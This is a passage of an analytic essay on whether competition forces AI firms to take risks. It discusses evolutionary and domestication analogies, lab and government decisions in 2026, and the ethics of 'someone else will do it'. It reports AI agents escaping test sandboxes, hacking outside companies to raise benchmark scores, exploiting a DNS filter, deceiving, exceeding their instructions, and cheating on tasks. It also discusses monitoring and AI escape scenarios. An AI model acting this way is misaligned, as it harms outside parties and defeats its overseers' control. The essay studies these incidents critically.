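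The number of capable actors explains much of the difference between the two cases. A country that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can concentrate on the plants that produce them. Anyone with a computer could copy an encryption program. Advanced AI resembles both, since training a leading model takes large data centres, but someone who obtains the finished model can copy it easily. Governments may have a fair chance of limiting who builds such models but a much smaller chance of limiting who uses a model that its developer has published.

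### Technologies that people did without

Human cloning is the exception that Barnett and colleagues take most seriously. They reply that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give a country any real advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. This is a reasonable answer, because a country loses little by holding back when the benefit is so distant. Cloning is therefore weak evidence about whether governments could forgo an AI system that would pay for itself within a year.

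Drago uses the wheel as an example. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on carts, although the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas loaded goods onto llamas but never harnessed them to carts. If the wheel would have helped, whole civilisations went without a useful technology for centuries. That counts against the claim that societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order. It counts less against the claim that useful technologies eventually prevail, since wheels are now common in Mexico. But the Spanish brought them, so we can't know whether Mesoamericans would have built carts on their own.

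Drago's more practical example is subsidized renewable energy. Solar and wind power could not compete with coal and oil for a long time, but governments and investors paid for them anyway, and they became cheap as manufacturers produced more. This fits the view of Barnett and colleagues that societies can easily restrain a technology when it has substitutes that work about as well for nearly the same price. Their example is nuclear power, which countries could replace with coal or gas. But the history of solar power shows that governments can help create a substitute, so a technology that seems irreplaceable today may have a competitor in twenty years if somebody pays to develop one. Drago hopes that AI tools that assist workers could become such a competitor to full automation. However, solar panels had a long record of falling costs by the time they outcompeted fossil fuels, and nobody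 yet knows whether assisted workers could keep up with full automation.

A determinist might dismiss the Mesoamerican case because it comes from a society unlike ours. In *No True Scotland*, Maas warns against doing this too quickly. He lists several standards people use to decide which past societies count as properly technological, such as monumental buildings, lasting art or a contribution to the industrial revolution, and finds problems with each. If we define civilisations as the societies that developed certain technologies, it is trivially true that all civilisations developed them. Cahokia, a large and complex society in what is now Illinois, had no writing system. Anyone who excludes it for that reason can't then cite writing as something that all civilisations converged on.

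Maas grants that recent societies can teach us more about modern technology. He also thinks competition between societies has played a large part in the history of technology, so he is not arguing that people can choose any technology they like. He objects that determinists may discard the evidence against them before weighing it. The surviving record is already biased in their favor. In the second century the Kushan built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but they burned down and almost nothing remains. Restraint probably leaves even fewer traces, since a ruler who decided against a new weapon would have left at most a letter.

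### When is an advantage decisive?

Barnett and colleagues limit their boldest claim to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Drago, who calls these "decisive" advantages, objects that the limit makes the claim impossible to refute, because whether countries adopt a technology determines whether its advantage counts as decisive.

Biological weapons show how easily this can happen. The United States renounced them in 1969, while the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and secretly expanded its programme. One could cite the American decision as proof that a great power can give up a dangerous weapon. A determinist could reply that the United States already had nuclear weapons, so biological ones offered no decisive advantage. That may well be true. But if the determinist would also have cited a decision to keep them as proof of inevitability,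 then neither decision could have counted against his view.

A fair test would define the advantage before anyone looked at the outcome. Researchers could collect forecasts that engineers, generals and investors wrote when a technology was new, and select those that promised a large, quick gain with no close substitute. They could then count how many capable countries held back, and for how long. It would count against Barnett and colleagues if many such technologies went unused for a generation, and against their critics if capable governments had often made serious joint efforts to stop such technologies and had hardly delayed them. The critics also can't count every short delay as successful steering, or explain every failure by saying that governments didn't really try.

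Neither the Mechanize essay nor Drago's reply attempts such a count. Both rely on examples chosen after the outcomes were known. The essay does make its prediction about AI in advance, which is to its credit, but it says only that full automation will prevail "in the long-run". It gives no date, so the absence of full automation by any particular year would not count against the prediction.

### Who does the selecting

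Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders, who choose which animals reproduce, before turning to natural selection, in which no one chooses. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that Hendrycks overlooks the importance of this difference. Populations that meet Lewontin's minimum conditions can still evolve in very different ways. Boudry and Friederich follow Godfrey-Smith in placing populations on several scales, from clear cases of Darwinian evolution to marginal ones. AI is some distance from the clear cases. Developers borrow ideas from unrelated systems and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, whereas most animals inherit their traits from their parents and change gradually. Above all, intelligent people decide which AI systems succeed.

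Boudry and Friederich compare AI with domesticated animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but it produces the opposite of selfishness. AI developers similarly decide which models to release, and GPT-4 did not produce its successor by competing in the wild. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI will undergo it, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection without a breeder.

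Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army could breed AI systems to kill. But the comparison does show that the result depends on what the breeders want, or on what the market rewards them for producing.

Hendrycks's best reply is that competition leaves developers little say in this. Boudry and Friederich answer with aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Passengers cared about crashes, regulators set standards, and an airline that neglected security could face ruinous lawsuits. Competition therefore need not reward carelessness, but much depends on conditions such as whether customers learn of failures. Plane crashes make the news, but few customers would hear about an insurer's wrongful refusals. Boudry and Friederich also concede that regulators of nuclear reactors can look for well-understood failures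 such as a loss of coolant, whereas AI could go wrong in far more ways.

### The 2026 exchange over domestication

Boudry pursued the comparison in a comment on the "evolvable AI" paper, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in July 2026. Müller and colleagues wrote in their reply that he agreed uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat, but thought they had overstated how close it was. He gives the full argument in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the essay he based the comment on.

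The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the better versions produce further versions. Müller and colleagues cite it as a sign that AI development is moving towards evolution without a breeder, but Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents reproduce, so people are still acting as breeders.

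Müller and colleagues had also argued that no single breeder is in charge where anyone can download and modify a model. Companies might select for obedience, but online platforms might then select for engagement and criminals for skill at attack. They thought this looked more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops without any central plan, and different breeders developed dogs in different directions. He adds that a model somebody has made addictive for profit is like a cigarette, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive, and that the harm in both cases comes from what people want.

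This shows that people do the selecting, but not that anyone controls the result. Many breeders together can produce something that none of them intended. In the simulated market that charged AI agents for every token, the researchers determined what succeeded by setting the prices, but nobody wanted the resulting agents to make arithmetic errors, as they did.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues argued that deception, whether it came from evolution or from training, could give AI systems leverage over people. A system could use that leverage to gain the ability to copy itself with variations, and so start uncontrolled evolution. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that today's models only appear to deceive, because nothing about their own survival is at stake. This is a sound point about motives, but it does less to settle whether apparent deception is dangerous, because a developer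 who relies on a model's false answers may release the wrong model even if the model wants nothing.

Boudry is also less worried about what would follow an escape. He notes that defenders have held off computer viruses for decades and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The computer viruses are weak evidence, because he and Friederich class most of them as marginal cases that copy themselves without varying. An escaped system could also do damage without being cleverer than people. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

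Boudry objects to the precautionary principle as well, because banning a technology can also do harm. For example, several governments suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although Covid-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. The two sides agree on the most important ban and disagree mainly about how urgent the danger is.

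### When a breeder stops being responsible

Critics fear that the language of selection hides the people who make decisions, but it can help identify them when someone does the selecting, as a breeder does, because we can ask who that was. Suppose a company trains fifty versions of a chatbot and releases the one that keeps users talking longest. The company has selected for long conversations. Its managers controlled the choice, and they knew or could have found out what else their measure rewarded, so they meet both of the usual conditions for blame.

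The answer becomes less clear as the number of breeders grows. No medieval farmer could have decided what wheat would become, and a customer who picks the cheapest insurer does not decide whether the industry keeps its reviewers. These people are responsible for their own small choices, but those who can change the terms for everyone, such as regulators or the people who decide which models a website hosts, bear more responsibility for the overall result.

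Breeders may also be unable to tell what they are selecting for, which is why Müller and colleagues worry about judging AI systems only by their behaviour. Boudry rightly replies that dog breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics, but dogs cannot recognise when they are being tested, as an AI system might. Developers who cannot tell what they are selecting for still have control but lack some of the relevant knowledge. Their ignorance excuses them less now that biologists have publicly described the problem.

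If AI systems copied themselves, varied and competed without anyone approving the copies, and nobody could stop them, they would have no breeder. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral. Saying that the systems' traits were "selected" would then not imply a culprit, just as it doesn't when we say that selection shaped a wild virus. Whoever released the systems, or carelessly let them escape, would still be to blame for that, just as someone who abandons a pack of dogs is to blame even though he doesn't choose their mates afterwards. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can leave an organism poorly equipped for life in the wild, but that some escape successfully anyway. Escaped AI systems would similarly start out with whatever traits their developers had given them, including any safeguards.

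An AI system might also take over the breeder's job from humans. Boudry and Friederich think a sufficiently advanced system would plan its own successors instead of leaving them to blind selection. The developers would remain responsible as long as they could stop the process or change its aims. A manager who approves each new model without looking at it still has control but chooses not to use it. If the developers could no longer intervene, we could blame them for handing over control, but not for each later choice the system made.

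## How much choice AI firms and governments have had in practice

Several decisions from 2026 help show whether AI companies and governments can hold back when they want to.

If competitive pressure leaves companies little choice, those in the same position should make much the same decisions, and any company that refuses to go along should lose its position. Companies with a lot of choice should make different decisions and survive. Similar decisions alone are weak evidence of pressure, so the companies that refuse to go along provide the best evidence.

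Both views may also be right, depending on how much a company would have to give up. A company that can easily release a model a month late may not survive a two-year delay. The size of each company's sacrifice therefore matters as much as its decision.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic withdrew that commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company will adopt whatever others do from a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole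 industry but will not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic pointed to competition to explain why it eased its AI safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a press statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

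Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in the post announcing it. It wrote that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and it doubted that any company could put some of the later safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

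A company with no rivals would face the same unclear tests and the same hackers, but it could wait for better tests and defences. Anthropic would risk falling behind its rivals if it waited. Competitive pressure is therefore part of Anthropic's explanation even where it writes about science or security.

But Anthropic was responding to a loss it had not yet suffered. It argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The board was acting on a prediction, which Dafoe compares to testing a wing in a wind tunnel. Anthropic also acknowledges that it had met its existing safeguards alone "at reasonable costs", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, so a cautious practice did spread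 among competitors for a while. The promise to pause stood for nearly two and a half years while Anthropic grew into a leading AI company. The company dropped it before the most demanding part took effect, so nobody knows how much it would have lost by keeping it.

Version 3.0 still contains two conditional promises. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model that lacks adequate safeguards if the company has a clear lead over its competitors. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless, which is the race Hendrycks describes. The second promise is also less likely to apply when there are more competitors. If five of them each had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance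 that all five would meet it is only about a third. Anthropic had published three further revisions by the end of May, which shows how easily a company can change a voluntary policy.

A less sympathetic reading is that Anthropic wanted to keep growing, and competition gave it a respectable reason to do so. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Many of them now expect it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. The organisers of a November statement against Anthropic also cited the decision. As evidence against this reading, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to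 pause, which would bind Anthropic too. But Anthropic gives up nothing by making such a call until others agree. The company's own estimates of what a pause would have cost it would be much better evidence.

### OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model

OpenAI's conduct that summer fits the other prediction better. On 21 July the company revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. New monitoring added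 roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it covered. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research.

Days earlier, Anthropic had concluded that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two leading labs as openly diverging while both prepared to go public. The labs were in similar positions but made different decisions, as we would expect if they had a lot of choice.

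Anthropic, however, had less reason than OpenAI to fear that its models could break out of a closed environment. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, but only after the company had accidentally given them internet access. The divergence between the companies was also modest. Axios pointed out that neither was stopping, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model behind much of the concern, within four weeks of its announcement.

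A clearer refusal came in September. In the Beijing News article *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, Luo (罗, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent assigned to identify the author of a blog post. On 20 September, it exploited a flaw in how its training environment filtered internet address look-ups to question an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to shut the run down. On 26 September, the company announced that it had paused training and testing of its newest models.

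Two days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it was also more persistent in completing tasks. By withholding the model, OpenAI gave up persistence that many customers would have paid for.

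OpenAI refused to release a finished model and was still a leading company when it released its next one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. On 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

This is weak evidence, because only 50 days passed between the two dates. Suppose a company that refused to release a model had an 80 per cent chance of losing its place within a year, with the risk running at a constant rate. Its chance of keeping its place for 50 days would still be 0.2^(50/365), or about 80 per cent. We would therefore probably have seen the same ranking even if companies that refused usually lost their place within a year.

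Refusing to release the model may also have lost OpenAI little business. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before. Customers therefore already had three new OpenAI models to choose from. Competition may not have favoured release anyway. Few businesses want an agent that lies to them or opens apps without permission, so OpenAI's commercial interests may have supported the same decision as its safety standards.

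Other pressures favoured caution. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios in August that even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave if it did not pause. Several of its senior safety staff had already left. Beaumont notes that the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, but OpenAI may not have chosen the timing, since it confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. OpenAI was also short of computing power, so it had less to lose by delaying a launch. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan so that it could serve existing ones.

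A defender of the pressure view could say that OpenAI merely gave in to different pressures. This would make the view very hard to test, since any decision has some pressure behind it. It would also leave room for choice, because if rivals punish caution while employees, customers and officials reward it, executives have to weigh one loss against another, and different executives may weigh them differently.

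### Asking rivals to slow down together

By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders were arguing that they could not go much further alone. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that "we must make deliberate choices" about the kind of world they want to build. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their proposal that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They also said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would keep cautious labs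 from falling behind.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies described the same pressure in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Their testimony is stronger evidence than an executive's, because most of them will never have to defend a decision to release a model. But they all signed the same text, so their signatures are not 1,386 independent observations.

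Their employers' views have also moved closer together. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published detailed views within five weeks and recommended very similar regulation. These rivals agree on little else, and may agree on this because they are in the same position, as Barkett argued about Altman's and Amodei's essays.

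Axios's comparison with a prisoner's dilemma makes the pressure view more precise. Suppose two rival labs each value racing alone at 4, both slowing down at 3, both racing at 1, and slowing down alone at 0. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. An agreement to slow down would therefore need inspections and penalties, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

If the lab values racing alone at only 2, perhaps because it fears an accident, it prefers to slow down if its rival does too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If the rival slows down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The lab should slow down whenever p is greater than one half, so it needs trustworthy information about its rival more than a threat of punishment.

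Altman and Brockman describe preferences of the second kind, and so does Anthropic when it promises to match careful competitors. If they mean it, they need far less from one another than they would in a prisoner's dilemma. However, Constantin points out that the OpenAI proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Without someone to check compliance, the proposal would not give even willing labs the information they need.

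Labs would also have to measure the same thing. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and expected new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that labs divide text into tokens differently, and that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Spreading the same total error over more tokens lowers log-perplexity, which is the average error per token. If one lab used 30 per cent more tokens than another for the same text, two models that predicted the text equally well would score 0.70 at the first lab and 0.91 at the second (0.91 ÷ 1.3 = 0.70). Labs could solve this by measuring error per word or per character,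 but they would have to agree to do so.

Luo is more suspicious. He accepts that the accidents were real and the warnings sincere enough, but observes that the companies calling for a slowdown are the ones developing AI fastest. A limit that nobody has reached does not restrict the leading company today, and it may hold back whoever is catching up. A company can also safely propose a rule it expects others to reject.

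In September, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI slowed down that summer and autumn without an agreement, which complicates its case for waiting until others agree. Its leaders evidently believe they can't slow down alone beyond some point, but nobody has found out where that point is.

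### Cheating rates and founders' votes

AI companies' products misbehave at very different rates, which would be unlikely if competition forced the companies to put up with the same faults. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), the security start-up Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated on their tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

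The two Google models are almost 55 percentage points apart, even though Google answers to the same shareholders for both. The best-scoring models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within about 7 points of one another. A company's position in the market therefore doesn't determine how its models behave.

It is less clear that anyone decided on these rates. Google may have judged that customers of the Flash model would tolerate more cheating, or its engineers may have learned how to prevent cheating only after they had finished that model. In the second case, the gap reflects what Google knew and is hardly evidence of how much choice it had. Competitive pressure could even explain the gap, if the two models face different rivals and one group of customers cares much more about price than reliability. To test a selection account, we would also need to know whether the models that cheat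 are gaining or losing users, which a single set of results can't show.

Anthropic's founders have written some protection from investors into the company's structure. Fortune describes the arrangement in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), an article on Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public. A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold shares in the company, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share. They lose this control if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share.

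The insurer's directors could lose their seats if shareholders disliked their caution. Anthropic's public shareholders will have no such power, so its leaders could delay a model for a year without fearing that shareholders would vote them out. The leaders created this arrangement themselves, and it makes them unusually free to choose in this respect.

Investors who can't outvote the founders can still put pressure on a company by selling their shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money for computing power and to reward employees with stock. Customers can also leave, no matter who controls the votes. Anthropic had no public shareholders when it dropped its promise in February, yet it still cited competition. Founders who control the votes can't blame future decisions on being outvoted, but we have yet to see them use that control to accept a serious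 loss.

### What the US government did

Anthropic complained in February that government action on AI safety had moved slowly. By June the US government was deciding who could use some of the most advanced models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are rules on what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. In the meantime the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and was approving access customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026).

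This episode makes it hard to maintain that nobody could stop a leading AI company. The Commerce Department needed no new law or treaty, and Anthropic stayed in business. The episode also casts some doubt on a premise of Anthropic's February decision. The company had treated an unhelpful political climate as a constraint to plan around, but the climate changed within four months.

Hendrycks argued that governments face some of the same pressure as companies, and the June order does not refute him. The order lasted only 19 days. States have also traditionally used export controls to compete, by keeping valuable technology from foreign rivals. If officials wanted to preserve an American advantage, they were competing, even though the order took two models off the market. The order shows that a government can overrule a company, but not whether a government would accept falling behind another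 country for the sake of safety.

The White House tried a gentler method in the autumn. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

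A shared deadline removes much of the disadvantage of going first, because a company that pays for auditors knows its rivals are paying too. The auditors might also become the checkers that Altman and Brockman's proposal lacks, if the January standards include that role. But the commitments are voluntary. Hiring an auditor also costs far less than delaying a model, so all six companies could meet both deadlines without giving up anything that matters to them in the race. The accord has no foreign signatories, so it doesn't change the pressure between countries.

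### Few companies and short periods

Most of the restraint that leading companies showed in 2026 came from OpenAI. Something specific to OpenAI, such as embarrassment over the July break-in, could therefore explain nearly all of that restraint, and there are few similar companies to compare OpenAI with.

The companies' stated reasons are also convenient for them. Anthropic cited competition to explain a decision that many people condemned, while OpenAI mentioned the competitive disadvantage of a pause for which it wanted credit. Both may have been telling the truth, but Alchian showed that even truthful businessmen can be wrong about why their industry is changing. Neither company has published figures for the customers or money it lost or expected to lose. Internal forecasts, letters from investors and records of the options that executives rejected would help test their explanations. Courts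 and regulators can demand such documents, but outside researchers usually can't.

The penalty for refusing may arrive late. In the invented market of careful and careless firms, the careful firms lose only about one percentage point of the market after one period, so an observer who stopped there would conclude that care carries almost no penalty. OpenAI may face such a delayed penalty. Luo reports that Altman put off the company's stock-market listing beyond 2026 because it still had a lot of safety work to do, while Anthropic has gone ahead with its own. If the listing gives Anthropic much more money for computing power, OpenAI could fall behind in 2027 or 2028 because of a decision that looked harmless at the time.

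A better test would be a case in which a company stopped releasing more capable models for a year or more while its rivals continued. OpenAI, by comparison, paused training for only two weeks.

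## Does competitive pressure excuse those who give in to it?

Suppose the insurer's directors were right about the pressure. Customers were leaving for cheaper rivals, no regulator was about to step in, and almost any other board would have voted as they did. Several hundred patients still went without treatment. The directors could argue that the harm would have happened without them, or that they would have lost too much by refusing. People often treat these as one excuse, but each needs different evidence. For example, a rich investor who could easily have afforded to turn down a dangerous project may know that somebody else would have paid for it. A small firm may face ruin if it refuses, even though nobody would have taken its place.

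### If I don't do it, someone else will

The replacement excuse rests on two factual claims, that somebody else would have done the same thing and that the result would then have been at least as bad. It also rests on the moral claim that an act is not wrong if it leaves the result no worse. If all three claims were true, the directors would have done nothing wrong, and so would have more than an excuse in Austin's sense.

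A person can accept that someone else would have done the same thing in their place and still deny that this excuses them. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for concealing huge losses at the energy company Enron. Fastow said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He compared the excuse to defending a murder by saying that another killer would have done it.

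The philosopher Jonathan Glover took the excuse more seriously in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He wrote that most of us are unlikely to give the argument much weight once we think of particular cases. Yet he found it very hard to challenge, especially for people who think that only consequences matter. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for an ethics course, Glover accepted that an act that really makes no difference is not wrong. He mostly disputed the factual claims instead, because he thought acts make a difference much more often than people admit.

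One common mistake is what Glover called a size illusion. A donor who says her gift won't make a significant difference to a famine is usually right, but she is usually wrong if she concludes that it won't make a significant difference to anyone, since it may save a life. The insurer's directors could make the same mistake. Keeping their reviewers would hardly have changed the national rate of wrongful refusals, but it would have mattered a great deal to the patients whose claims the reviewers would have saved from refusal.

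People also ignore effects that are too small to notice. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. If each bandit took one bean from every plate, no villager could detect any single bandit's theft, but the village would go hungry. Glover concluded that we should count each bandit's act as a fraction of the total harm and not as zero, so each has in effect stolen one lunch. If fifty insurers each made appeals slightly more tiresome and patients gradually stopped appealing, we could divide the harm among the insurers in the same way.

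This reasoning doesn't cover cases where someone else would fully replace whoever refuses. If a hundred and first bandit had been waiting to take any beans another bandit left, the village would have lost the same number whether or not one of the hundred refused. Glover's remaining reply is that refusals have side effects. A political party that loses votes looks hopeless and so loses more, and a vote for it may slow that decline without changing who wins. Similarly, an insurer that keeps its reviewers may show others that a firm can survive with them, or preserve the reviewing profession until a regulator acts.

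### What one refusal prevents

"Someone else will" usually means "someone else probably will", and the difference can matter a lot. Suppose a firm is considering a product that would do $100 million of harm over five years, and there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival would launch the same product if the firm refused. Refusing then prevents $10 million of harm on average. If the firm launches the product to earn $3 million, it is putting that gain ahead of preventing an average of $10 million of harm to other people.

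The rival may also need time. If it would launch six months later and the harmful period still ended on the same date, a tenth of the harm would disappear even when replacement happened. In general, a refusal prevents this share of the expected harm:

1 − p × (1 − d) × r

Here p is the probability of replacement, d is the fraction of the period lost to delay, and r is the replacement's harm relative to the original firm's. With p = 0.9, d = 0.1 and an equally harmful rival (r = 1), refusing prevents 19 per cent of the harm, nearly double the 10 per cent it would prevent without the delay.

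Refusing does less good if the replacement is more harmful. With the same probability and delay, a rival that did 20 per cent more harm would reduce the benefit of refusing to about 3 per cent, and one that did 30 per cent more would turn it into a loss of about 5 per cent. A firm can therefore argue that it ought to stay if it is sufficiently more careful than whoever would replace it.

### The careful firm that stays

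Governments use this argument to defend arms sales. In 2016 some British members of parliament wanted to suspend weapons sales to Saudi Arabia, after allegations that its forces had used British arms for war crimes in Yemen. Falk and colleagues quote Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, who replied that other Western countries would happily supply the arms "with nothing like the same compunctions". Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2026 for no longer promising to pause AI development even if its competitors did not.

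The argument can be sound. A careful company at the frontier can develop safety methods that others copy, and can tell governments what the newest systems do. If it withdrew, its customers, computers and some of its staff might go to a less careful company. If the company is right about all this, it is justified in staying, and we should not blame it.

But the company has to show that it behaves better than its replacement would. It must also count its effect on its rivals, which it will miss if it looks only at its own products. Imagine five firms with equal market shares. Four do a normal amount of harm and the careful one does half as much, so the industry does 10 per cent less harm than it would with a fifth normal firm. But if competition from the careful firm makes the other four hurry and do 15 per cent more harm, the industry's total harm is 2 per cent higher than it would be with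 a fifth normal firm. The break-even point is an increase of 12.5 per cent.

The justification also weakens each time the careful firm copies its rivals to keep up. An insurer could say that it stays in the market because it reviews refusals and others don't. If it drops review to stay in the market, that reason no longer holds. It might answer that it will use its position to do good later, but then it should be able to say what would make it leave, because otherwise the same argument would support every further concession.

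The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that better consequences settle such questions, even when the facts are clear. In a 1973 essay he described George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no such objection and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce, would tell George to accept because George would then feed his family and slow the research.

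Williams argued that this advice overlooks that each of us is more responsible for what we do ourselves than for what other people do because we refused. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around. If he has to drop it whenever other people's plans make that useful, he becomes a channel for those plans and loses what Williams called his integrity.

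A utilitarian can reply that George is putting his conscience ahead of the people the weapons will kill. That reply is strong if George could slow the work, but much weaker if he is only guessing that he could, as most new employees would be. Williams's argument also fits people better than firms, because a company's engineers have lives built around commitments and the company does not. An engineer who thinks full automation would be a disaster need not accept a job at Mechanize just because a keener engineer would take it.

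### Five firms with the same excuse

The excuse that someone else would have caused the harm anyway seems weaker when every rival has also gone ahead. Suppose five firms release dangerous systems in the same week, and any one release would have been enough to cause the whole harm. Each firm can truthfully say that its own refusal would not have prevented the harm. If that excused each of them, none would have done wrong, even though together they caused a harm they could have avoided by all refusing.

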